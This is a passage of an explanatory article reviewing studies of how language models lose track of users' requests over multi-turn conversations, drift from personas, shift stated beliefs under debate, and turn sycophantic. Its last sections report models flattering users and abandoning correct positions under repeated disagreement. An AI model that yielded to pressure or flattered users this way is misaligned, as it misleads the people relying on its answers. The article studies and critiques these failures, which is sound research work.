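People who use chat models often explain what they want a piece at a time or change their minds halfway through, whereas the director in a matching game knows from the start which figure the matcher should pick. Researchers can study both habits with a simulated user, a program that plays the user's part. They build each conversation around a task with a known answer, so they can tell whether the model ended up doing what the user wanted.

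### One instruction in several pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces that a user might mention separately. In one original instruction, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%, and the model must work out his profit. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

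A language model proposed the pieces of each instruction, and the researchers checked them by hand. GPT-4o-mini then played the user. It could see the whole instruction and the conversation so far, and in each turn it revealed at most one piece, choosing the one that best fitted the tested model's last reply. For example, if the tested model asked about repairs, the user could answer. The researchers didn't tell the tested model that more information was coming.

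Laban and colleagues compared three conditions:

1. The user gives the original instruction in one message.
2. The user gives all the pieces in one message, as a list.
3. The user reveals the pieces over several turns.

The second condition is a control, because rewording an instruction might lose information or make it harder to follow. Scores on the list averaged 95.1% of those on the original, so rewording explains little of what happened in the third condition, where scores were on average 39% lower than on the original. That is a relative fall, which would take a score of 80 down to about 49. (The paper's introduction instead describes a drop from 90% to 65%, a relative fall of only 28%.)

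The experiment tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task. Each instruction was run ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. Even GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, did much worse on every task when the pieces of an instruction came separately.

| Task (GPT-4.1, scores out of 100) | Original | List | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
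| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scoring even favoured the third condition, since a model could try again after each new piece and kept its best score.

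A seventh task, translation, showed no such fall in the two models tested on it. Each turn added two sentences to a document, and a model can translate these without revising the earlier ones. The problem seems to occur when new information changes the whole answer. It can begin by the second message. In tests with 31 complex instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points to 49 when the information came in two messages instead of one.

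### Less able or less consistent?

Laban and colleagues divided the fall in scores into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same instruction, roughly its score in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the instruction was given in pieces over several turns, aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a good run and a bad run of the same instruction were 50 points apart.

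They conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become much less reliable. However, four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, for which these two measures are very coarse. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, ten runs of one such instruction work out as follows:

| Correct runs out of ten | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
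| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither measure would change if a model went from eight correct runs to two. High aptitude on these tasks therefore means only that the model sometimes gets the right answer. The average across runs matters more to a user who has the conversation once.

Reducing the randomness in the models' word choices did little to improve reliability. Even at the lowest setting for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability stayed at around 30 points, since one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

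### Early guesses

In one conversation, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries without saying what they are. The model invents four kinds, including a chocolate croissant, and estimates their calories instead of asking which pastries he made. Over the next five turns, the user reveals that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. The total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000 calories.

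When the user gives the one-third rule, the model applies it to the croissant it invented. After the last piece of the request, it correctly calculates 45,000 calories for the muffins but gives that as its answer, leaving out the rolls. This is semantic drift, because the model began by adding up everything and ended by counting only the latest item, although the user never stopped asking for a total.

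Laban and colleagues found signs of the same process across the experiment. In the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting would have helped, since models may guess earlier on harder problems. In three other tasks, the models' answers also grew longer with each attempt, as they would if the models were patching old answers instead of starting again. The middle of the conversation had the least influence. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% were to documents from the second.

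A test of one remedy provides better evidence. At the end of a failed conversation, the user told the model that its answers were wrong and listed all the pieces of the request again. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, so the recap corrected about 43% of the failures. When given only the list in a new conversation, GPT-4o scored 90.9. Even if every task that failed with the list had also failed over several turns, a new conversation would still have corrected about 78% of the original failures. The model had all the information in both cases, so its own earlier replies, or some other part of the old conversation, probably hurt its performance.

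Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn helped less, raising the score to 65.3. Warning the model that the user might leave things out, and telling it that it could ask for clarification, raised the score by only about a point. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model combine everything they have told it into one request, then use that request to start a new chat. Reading the request first lets users check how the model interpreted what they said.

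The newest models in these tests date from April 2025. The tests included two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose performance fell about as much as the other models' did.

### Did the models misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that training encourages a model to guess early, and that it guesses what an average user would want. If the actual user wants something else but doesn't object, the model may treat each further message as approval of its guess.

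They separate working out what the user wants from doing it:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*), summed over every possible intent *I*

Suppose a user asks for a "conservative" plan, meaning a cheap one. If the model reads the word that way in 60% of conversations, produces a good cheap plan in 95% of those, and never produces one otherwise, the user gets a good plan 57% of the time. Almost all the failures come from misreading the word, and a better planner could not fix those.

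The formula assumes the disputed claim that once the intent is settled, the conversation has no further effect on the reply. In Laban and colleagues' test, a recap of the user's whole request produced worse answers than the same list did in a new chat, so the assumption appears to be false for GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues built a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites the user's messages as one complete request for a second model, the assistant, to answer. To write rules for the mediator, another model compared failed conversations with the original instructions for the same tasks, using five examples from each of four tasks. Liu and colleagues excluded those examples from the test and put the remaining pieces in a logical order.

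| Model | Original instruction | Over several turns | With the mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on the original instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator clearly helps, and the GPT-5.2 scores show that a much newer model still had the problem. These results don't prove that misreading was the cause, because the mediator both interprets what the user wants and gives the assistant a fresh start without its old guesses. One of the rules the mediator learned was to ignore the assistant's earlier responses, which is what one would recommend if Laban and colleagues were right.

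Liu and colleagues argue that remembering is not the same as understanding. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system that retrieves earlier facts raised it to 56.5. But a summary can preserve the model's own guesses, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations either. A cleaner test would remove the model's earlier replies and leave the user's messages unchanged. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses the same kind of conversation to study how much of a model's later behaviour is due to its earlier replies.

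Training has closed most of the gap in this test, although Liu and colleagues claim that bigger models and better training alone cannot close it, because users leave out information that no model could recover. Real users often do leave out such information, but the simulated user in this test has revealed every piece by the last turn. The models in *Found in Conversation* (2026) learned from their own single-turn performance to handle instructions given in pieces, and recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance, though the smallest model lost some of its single-turn ability.

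The case for a mediator is stronger when people express themselves differently from one another and the system knows their habits. This experiment had only one kind of simulated user, with no personal habits to learn. Like an automatic summary, a mediator can also create a hidden misunderstanding if it misinterprets an ambiguous phrase when rewriting it.

### A request that changes

So far the user's intent has stayed the same, and only the model's information about it has grown. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, let the intent change too. They describe it at turn *t* as a state with four parts:

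*I*ₜ = (*f*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *C*ₜʳᵉᵛ, *y*ₜ)

The function *f* is the task, *C* is the set of details that define it, *C*ʳᵉᵛ is the set the user has revealed, and *y* is the right answer. A user can reveal a detail, revise one already given, or switch to a related task that keeps some of the details. The table shows all three in their example of a restaurant search.

| User's message | Change | What the user wants | Details the model has |
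|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me a good restaurant in New York" | None | To find a vegan restaurant in New York | New York |
| "I forgot to mention, I'm vegan" | Reveal | The same | New York, vegan |
| "Wait, make that Brooklyn" | Revise | To find a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn | Brooklyn, vegan |
| "Now book me a table" | Switch | To book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn | Brooklyn, vegan |

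A mistake at the end would show which change the model had failed to follow. If it books a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, it has missed the change of location to Brooklyn. If it books a steakhouse in Brooklyn, it has lost the vegan requirement. If it gives another list of restaurants, it has missed the switch from listing to booking.

The user announces each change, so they are not semantic drift. But if the model replies "Brooklyn, got it" and then keeps searching in Manhattan, the misunderstanding stays hidden until the user looks at the address.

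Tack and colleagues start with a task that already has an answer, make it the user's final request, and invent a history that leads to it. The history may include a wrong detail for the user to correct, or an earlier task that leads naturally to the final one. Changing a request would normally change the right answer, so this method avoids the need to write a new answer key for every conversation. GPT 5.1 wrote the additions and also checked that they did not alter the final answer. The original marking program can then score the model's last reply, but nothing scores the earlier ones.

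### The effect of six changes

Tack and colleagues tested nine models on 200 grade-school maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 web-research questions and 50 software repairs. Each conversation contained six changes, two of each type, over seven turns. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the models, first when the user stated the final request directly, then after the six changes.

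| Model | Maths | Database | Research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The fall in maths is the most convincing. GPT 5.5 solved 198 of the 200 problems directly but only 161 after the changes, and every other model lost at least 16 points. On software repair, GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

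GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on software repair. In this test, a model can give a computer up to 100 commands per turn. According to Tack and colleagues, several models, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit. Fewer than 4% of commands edited or ran code, and most of the rest searched through files. A zero therefore means that the model produced no working repair before it ran out of commands, though it may have understood the request. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200.

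Switching tasks lowered maths scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% after two reveals and 97.0% after two revisions, but 87.5% after two switches. GPT 5.1's score fell when a conversation had more changes, but not when it only had more turns. It scored 87.0% with three changes in four turns, 87.5% when three repeated turns extended that conversation to seven, and 82.0% with six changes in seven turns.

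In another maths test, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 at the end of each turn to state what the user currently wanted, and a model judge marked its answers. The answers were right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions, but only 82% of the time in those with two switches. At least some of the errors after a switch therefore seem to occur because the model misunderstood what the user wanted, rather than because it went along with something it knew to be wrong.

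Losing track of the user's request probably explains only part of the drop in scores. In the database task, GPT 5.5 scored 65% after two switches. When the software correctly restated the user's current request at every turn, the score rose to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved when the user asked directly. If those differences are real, two thirds of the loss came from not keeping track of the request, and the rest from failing to act on it while the old material was still in the conversation. With only 100 questions, this split is very rough. An ordinary system also couldn't restate the request so reliably, because it has no correct record of what the user wants. A simpler remedy, telling the model to list the relevant conditions before answering, also helped.

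Training on changing requests also helped in a small test. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, improved from 64% to 76% on the maths conversations after fewer than 50 training steps, and stayed at about 95% when the user asked directly. Turning on reasoning barely changed GPT 5.1's scores, which went from 83% to 82% in maths and from 64% to 66% on database queries.

### Later results

Newer models still have trouble on some tasks. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several turns lowered eight models' scores by an average of 36.3 points. When someone proposed a change, scores fell another 5.6 points if it was accepted and 8.1 if it was rejected. The drop after rejected changes suggests that models sometimes treat a suggestion as settled once someone mentions it.

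Much of that extra loss may not come from spreading the task over several turns. Putting the same discussion and decision into a single message lowered scores by 5.7 points for an accepted change and 7.5 for a rejected one, compared with stating the final task directly. Models evidently have trouble working out which of several stated requirements still applies, whether those requirements appear in one message or several. In programming, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at least 85% accurate in every multi-turn condition, so the problem is not inevitable in conversation.

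*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that look up documents before answering. Some models lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded the question as clues, and others only when the clues came over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

A model's score can fall over a conversation even when it has understood the earlier turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. The model used as a judge did not have the evidence Claude had gathered for earlier requests, so it may have marked down correct answers that reused that evidence. *TurnFlow* (2026) tests nine recent models on 490 scenarios that are closer to the restaurant booking. It describes models that give helpful replies along the way but fail to combine all of the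 user's requirements in the final decision.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) adds requests that the user later withdraws, and keeps a request only if obeying it would change the model's score. Otherwise, a model could overlook the withdrawal and still pass.

### How realistic are the users?

Simulated users are usually easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, more alike in style and less likely to be ambiguous or frustrated, and models succeeded with them more often than with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models playing users are predictable and write unusually well-organised messages. This matters for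 training as well as testing, because an assistant trained with such users may learn to expect people to be clear and patient.

Laban and colleagues think their results underestimate the problem because their simulated user always states the overall aim first, never gives up, and has given the full request by the last turn. People may not do the same. In a study that Laban and colleagues cite, participants given a complete instruction to convey by chat included all of it only 34% of the time.

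But the simulated user is also less helpful than many people would be, because it seldom corrects the model's guesses. A person who had said nothing about croissants would probably object as soon as the model invented one, and that correction might save the conversation. The simulation could therefore make models look better or worse than they would with real people, and only trials with human users can show which error is larger.

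The users in Tack and colleagues' tests are even less responsive. In most of the tests, templates turn each scheduled change into a message beginning with something like "Wait, I need to correct that", whatever the model has just said. If the model asks a question, the user continues with the script instead of answering. Some messages are also odd. In one sample, the user corrects an earlier detail and says that a regular hexagon divides into eight equilateral triangles. It divides into six, so a careful listener would question the correction.

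*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses series of questions from real patients instead of simulated users. GPT-5's average score, assigned by a model judge, fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later questions. This suggests that the decline also occurs outside artificial conversations, but follow-up questions may be harder, and the patients were not responding to GPT-5's answers.

None of the three main studies tests the kind of misunderstanding in the party conversation. Laban and colleagues accepted a set of pieces only if, in trial runs, models given the list scored at least 80% as well as models given the original instruction. A piece that models regularly misread would have failed this check, so phrases such as "keep the budget conservative" were likely to drop out before the experiment began. The remaining pieces were mostly requirements with one clear meaning, which the models failed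 to combine. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out misunderstandings over terminology.

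## How models' answers and stated beliefs shift as a conversation grows

A long conversation gives a model more chances to misread the user, but whether drift keeps growing depends largely on how often someone corrects the misreadings. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

### Why drift can level off

Suppose a user and a model start with the same reading of "conservative", and on each turn there is a 2% chance that the model silently switches to another. If nobody repairs the misreading, about 45% of conversations (1 − 0.98³⁰) contain one after 30 turns. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance on each turn that someone repairs an existing misreading.

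| Turns | Conversations with a current misreading, no repair | The same, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 30 | 45% | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% |

To see where the right-hand column stops, let *m* be the share of conversations with a current misreading, *p* the chance of a new one and *r* the chance of a repair. On each turn, a share *p*(1 − *m*) of conversations acquire a misreading and a share *rm* lose one:

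change in *m* = *p*(1 − *m*) − *rm* = *p* − (*p* + *r*)*m*

The share stops changing when this equals zero, at *m* = *p*/(*p* + *r*). Here that is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. Halving the rate of misreading or doubling the rate of repair would lower it to about 9%.

Misreadings can still cause harm at a steady 17%. An average one lasts ten turns (1/*r*), during which the user may pay a deposit, and 45% of conversations will have had at least one by turn 30. The 10% chance of repair is also too high for some misreadings. In the party conversation, nothing exposes the misreading until the total appears, so *r* is close to zero for most of the planning.

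### Distance from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in real models levels off too. At each turn, they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the user's original goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *T*(*y*) × ln(*T*(*y*)/*R*(*y*)), summed over every possible next word *y*

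*T* is the tested model's probability and *R* is the reference model's. *D* is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the tested model assigns more probability to words that are unlikely under the reference model.

The experiments used two kinds of conversation. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, each time in three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. From the second turn, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, such as "Add a personal anecdote." The second kind came from τ-Bench, a set of simulated shopping and airline conversations. The tested models played the customer, with a fixed goal and personality, while another program played the service agent. The models were two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2 7B.

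In both, the divergence moved up and down within a band instead of climbing. In some of the τ-Bench runs it even fell slightly.

This finding is about distance from GPT-4.1, not from what the user means. Suppose the user wants a cheap party and the next word must be either "cheap" or "cautious".

| Tested model's chance of "cheap" | Reference model's chance of "cheap" | Divergence | Does the tested model usually follow the user's meaning? |
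|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | No |
| 90% | 10% | 1.76 | Yes |

The divergence is zero when both models misread the user in the same way. If only the reference model misreads the user, the tested model seems to have drifted. Two models can also diverge because one tends to write "cheap" and the other "inexpensive". Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 is only a proxy for the truth. They also used a model judge, OpenAI's o1, to score how well the replies in τ-Bench fitted the customer's goal.

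Another difficulty with the rewriting task is that a model counts as drifting if it adds the anecdote, because its standing instructions make the rules mandatory. In an ordinary chat, a user who asks for an anecdote has changed the request, much as the user in the restaurant search did by moving it to Brooklyn, so adding the anecdote would not be semantic drift.

### Is anything pulling the model back?

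To explain the levelling off, Dongre and colleagues propose that the next turn's divergence equals the current one, plus a systematic change that depends on its size, plus noise, minus the effect of any reminder. If a large divergence tends to shrink, something is pulling the model back. They looked for this pull by fitting a straight line:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

A negative *b* means that high values tend to fall, and the line predicts a steady level at −*a*/*b*. The misreading example has the same form, with *a* = *p* and *b* = −(*p* + *r*) = −0.12, so change is gradual and most misreadings present on one turn remain on the next.

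The fitted values of *b* were much more extreme, between −0.96 and −1.43 without reminders. When *b* is −1, the next turn's divergence doesn't depend on the current one. Unrelated readings scattered around a fixed average would give the same result, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. The fits therefore can't distinguish a pull towards the goal from noise. The fit for the smaller Llama with reminders has a *b* of −2.44. Taken literally, this means every departure from the steady level leads to a larger one in the opposite direction, so the divergence wouldn't settle.

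Eight turns also provide only seven changes between turns per conversation. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself, which should be zero, is below 0.05 in one part of the paper and settles at about 1.8 in another. The paper supports only a narrower finding, that these models did not move steadily further from GPT-4.1 over a handful of turns.

### What reminders change

In half of the τ-Bench conditions, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal to the tested model at turns 4 and 7.

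| Tested model | Average divergence, without → with reminders | Judge's score out of 5, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The judge's scores rose by more than the divergence fell, and they are more directly relevant to the customer's goal. The paper calls the reduction in the steady level of divergence consistent, but its own estimates show that with reminders, the level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama and rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

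A bigger test with newer models also found that reminders partly reduce drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four model judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the student's full description slowed it by 35% to 38%. Reminding the model only when its behaviour had changed worked no better than reminding it on a schedule.

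Specific corrections reduced the rate by 87%. Another model wrote them after receiving the student's early and current ratings for each symptom, and it addressed the ones that had changed. The same ratings were then used to measure success, so the corrections targeted exactly what the judges would score. They also aimed to return the student to its behaviour in the first four turns, so any misreading of the description in those turns would have become part of the target.

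None of these methods eliminated drift. A reminder also repeats only the user's words, without clarifying what they mean. Repeating "keep the budget conservative" may help if the model has stopped following the request after ten turns about deposits. But if the model interprets "conservative" as cautious and the user meant something else, repeating the phrase won't help, because it still fits the model's interpretation.

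### Longer conversations

In experiments with more turns, results differ on whether the shift grows as the conversation gets longer. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns, in which 90% of the verdicts were the same. The earlier verdicts biased the new one, but the bias did not grow with the number of turns.

Drift can also level off at a high error rate. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three older models on 100-turn conversations that required them to track something, such as the stock in several warehouses. A user might report that warehouse B has received 40 crates, then ask how many it holds. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20 and stayed there. In the formula above, a steady error rate of 90% would mean that errors arise nine times as readily as they are corrected.

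The number of events to remember also kept growing, so drift alone can't explain the fall in accuracy. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current stock or budget, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%. GPT-4o-mini's replies to the same question became more alike as its accuracy fell, so judging the model by its consistency would have been misleading.

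In another experiment, reported in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models repeatedly edit a document and then reverse the edit, so that a perfect model would always return the original. GPT 5.4's documents scored 73% for similarity to the original after 20 edits, 66% after 50 and 59% after 100. The losses slowed but did not stop over the 100 edits. Each edit took place in a new session containing only the latest version, so once a detail was gone, nothing in the session could restore it. A chat can similarly lose details for good if its software keeps replacing earlier turns with a summary of the previous summary.

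### When stated beliefs change

A model's opinions can shift during a conversation, as can its interpretation of a request. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking a model a question, having it take part in a discussion or read something, and then asking the same question again. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives.

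After ten rounds of discussion on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had switched sides in 54.7% of cases. In one dilemma, street artists have a permit to gather but none for loudspeakers and projections, and the neighbours have complained about noise. The model had to choose, without hedging, between a statement in favour of letting the show go ahead and one against. It then debated another model that had started on the opposite side.

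The 54.7% figure is the share of GPT-5's forced choices that switched sides. A model that is almost undecided can switch after a slight change of view. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side. The figure may not hold for all its opinions, because Geng and colleagues selected questions on which the two models began by disagreeing, and these are probably easier to shift than questions on which all models agree. Some switches may be noise, since a model can answer a close question differently on two attempts.

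The figure for Grok 4 comes from a different exercise. It answered 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty, before and after reading texts from the opposing side, and 27.2% of its choices changed. Nobody argued with it, but its instructions to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document" may have led it to keep answering in that spirit.

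Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than its sentences about the topic. They tested this on ten questions with three conservative texts, which had led Grok 4 to change 90% of its answers. It still changed 90% when they hid the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, and it changed 77% when it read only the ten closest. The framing was evidently enough to change most of Grok 4's answers, but so were a few relevant sentences.

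The effect of length varied. In conversations designed to persuade, models changed their stated choices early and then mostly settled, but the actions they chose kept changing over ten rounds. Longer conservative texts generally produced more switches, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all.

### Did behaviour follow?

Geng and colleagues tested whether models would act on their new answers by asking them what they would do in a situation or giving them tools to use. In one case, the model worked at a border checkpoint and could list applicants, inspect their papers, and approve or deny entry. It denied entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing. GPT-5-mini, the judge model, labelled the denial as support for stricter immigration controls.

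That label is doubtful, since an officer who favours open borders might also turn away someone without documents because the rules require it. A change in that choice could reflect a different view of the rules, the job or the policy.

| Model and activity | Stated choices that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
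| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

These totals can't establish the abstract's claim that the changes in behaviour "align with stated belief shifts". GPT-5's two percentages add up to less than 100, so all of its changes in action could have occurred in cases where its stated choice stayed the same. For Claude and Gemini, actions changed more often than stated choices did. Asking a model whether it still holds a view is therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will do.

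### Changing one's mind for a reason

A model that never changed its answer would be a poor discussion partner. If two models disagree about a yes-or-no question and every debate ends with one of them giving way, half of their answers will change. Some of GPT-5's switches may well have been improvements. One of the safety questions was a request for a detailed guide to giving gifts to public officials, under an invented law that made this legal. Geng and colleagues suggest that Claude often refused such requests and persuaded its partner that they might be harmful. Geng and colleagues told the models that wrote the moral dilemmas to avoid an obviously correct answer, so there is no answer key for marking those switches right or wrong.

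A change of opinion is also different from semantic drift. GPT-5's opinion about the street artists could change while "allow the show" kept the same meaning. The change would undermine shared understanding if the model began to use a different standard without saying so. For example, it might call a £7,500 party too expensive at turn 3 and reasonable at turn 40. If the user has raised her limit, the new answer is right. If nothing relevant has changed, the model may now be using "too expensive" differently from her, and she has no reason to suspect it.

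Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, try to separate revision based on evidence from drift without it. They assembled 2,400 histories, partly written by people and partly generated, in which a user talks to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, and in others the conversation leans towards a different view without offering any. Human annotators recorded the user's stance after each session, and seven models estimated it from the transcripts. The most useful of the four scores is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

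index = share of evidence sessions in which the estimate moved − share of no-evidence sessions in which it moved

A model whose estimate moved in 70% of the first kind and 20% of the second would score +0.50. When the models could also retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, GPT-4o +0.42 and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, +0.19.

Every model's overall score in BeliefShift was positive, as were the politics scores for the three models with a breakdown by topic. Yet the paper concludes that current models respond more to conversational pressure than to evidence, "especially politics". BeliefShift measures how well a model follows someone else's changes of mind and doesn't test the model's own opinions. The transcripts were also fixed in advance, so the models could not influence the user.

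Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off in which models that follow real revisions well resist drift poorly. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but among the five models other than GPT-4o and Claude, those that did better on one score also did better on the other. The score for resisting drift is flawed because its printed formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual stance. If the user's stance hasn't changed, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score, no matter how much its estimate has changed.

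The idea behind the index is sounder than these results, and it can be roughly applied to the experiment by Geng and colleagues. In a further test, one model tried to persuade another using a single technique. GPT-5 switched sides in 72.7% of cases when its partner relied on facts and research, and in 64.4% when its partner relied on the support of respected people, a difference of only +0.08. The comparison is loose, because the facts may have been wrong and a respected person's opinion can also be evidence. Still, the small difference suggests that most of GPT-5's switches did not depend on being given facts, which is a better reason for concern than the 54.7%.

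## Sycophancy in long conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become overly flattering and agreeable. A user can bring out similar behaviour in other models by repeatedly disagreeing with them. Models may also behave this way without any pressure if they have a record of the user's views, habits and earlier conversations.

### Five turns of disagreement

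*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's withdrawal to argue that such failures show most clearly over several turns. Its test, SYCON Bench, contains 500 conversations of five turns each. In 100 of them, the model must defend one side of a debate, and the user answers each reply with the same message, which begins "I do not agree with your argument" and gives no reasons. In the other 400, the user's first question assumes that a stereotype or false claim is true, and the later messages defend it, for example with a personal story. GPT-4o judges whether each reply keeps to the expected position.

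The test has two measures. Turn of flip is the number of replies that keep to the position before the first one that departs from it, or 5 if none does. Number of flips is how often a reply takes a different side from the reply before it. (This counts the first turn as turn 0, which fits the published scores, some of which are below 1.)

Suppose a user keeps insisting that £7,500 is fine for a frugal party, and a model's five replies are, in order, too much, too much, fine, too much and fine. Two replies give the original answer before the first change, so the turn of flip is 2. The answer then changes at the third, fourth and fifth replies, so the number of flips is 3. The table compares this with three other possible conversations.

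| The model's behaviour | Its five replies | Turn of flip | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavers | Too much, too much, fine, too much, fine | 2 | 3 |
| Gives way for good | Too much, too much, fine, fine, fine | 2 | 1 |
| Agrees from the start | Fine, every time | 0 | 0 |
| Never gives way | Too much, every time | 5 | 0 |

A low number of flips means little on its own, since a model that agrees with everything never flips.

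In the debates, GPT-4o held out for an average of 4.67 turns and o3-mini for 4.97. GPT-4o held out for only 2.92 turns when the question contained a false fact and 1.23 when it contained a stereotype. The debate scores partly reflect how well the models follow instructions, because they were told which side to take. Asking the small model Qwen 2.5 7B to reason as a third person named Andrew raised its average from 0.83 turns to 4.02 in debates, but lowered it from 1.93 to 1.75 on false facts.

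Hong and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They conclude that this training makes models more sycophantic, but their scores are mixed. After the training, five models gave way sooner when the question contained a stereotype, while four held out longer when it contained a false fact.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found equally mixed results in the human preference data that developers use for such training. In one widely used collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In a newer collection from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

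### Up to 25 turns

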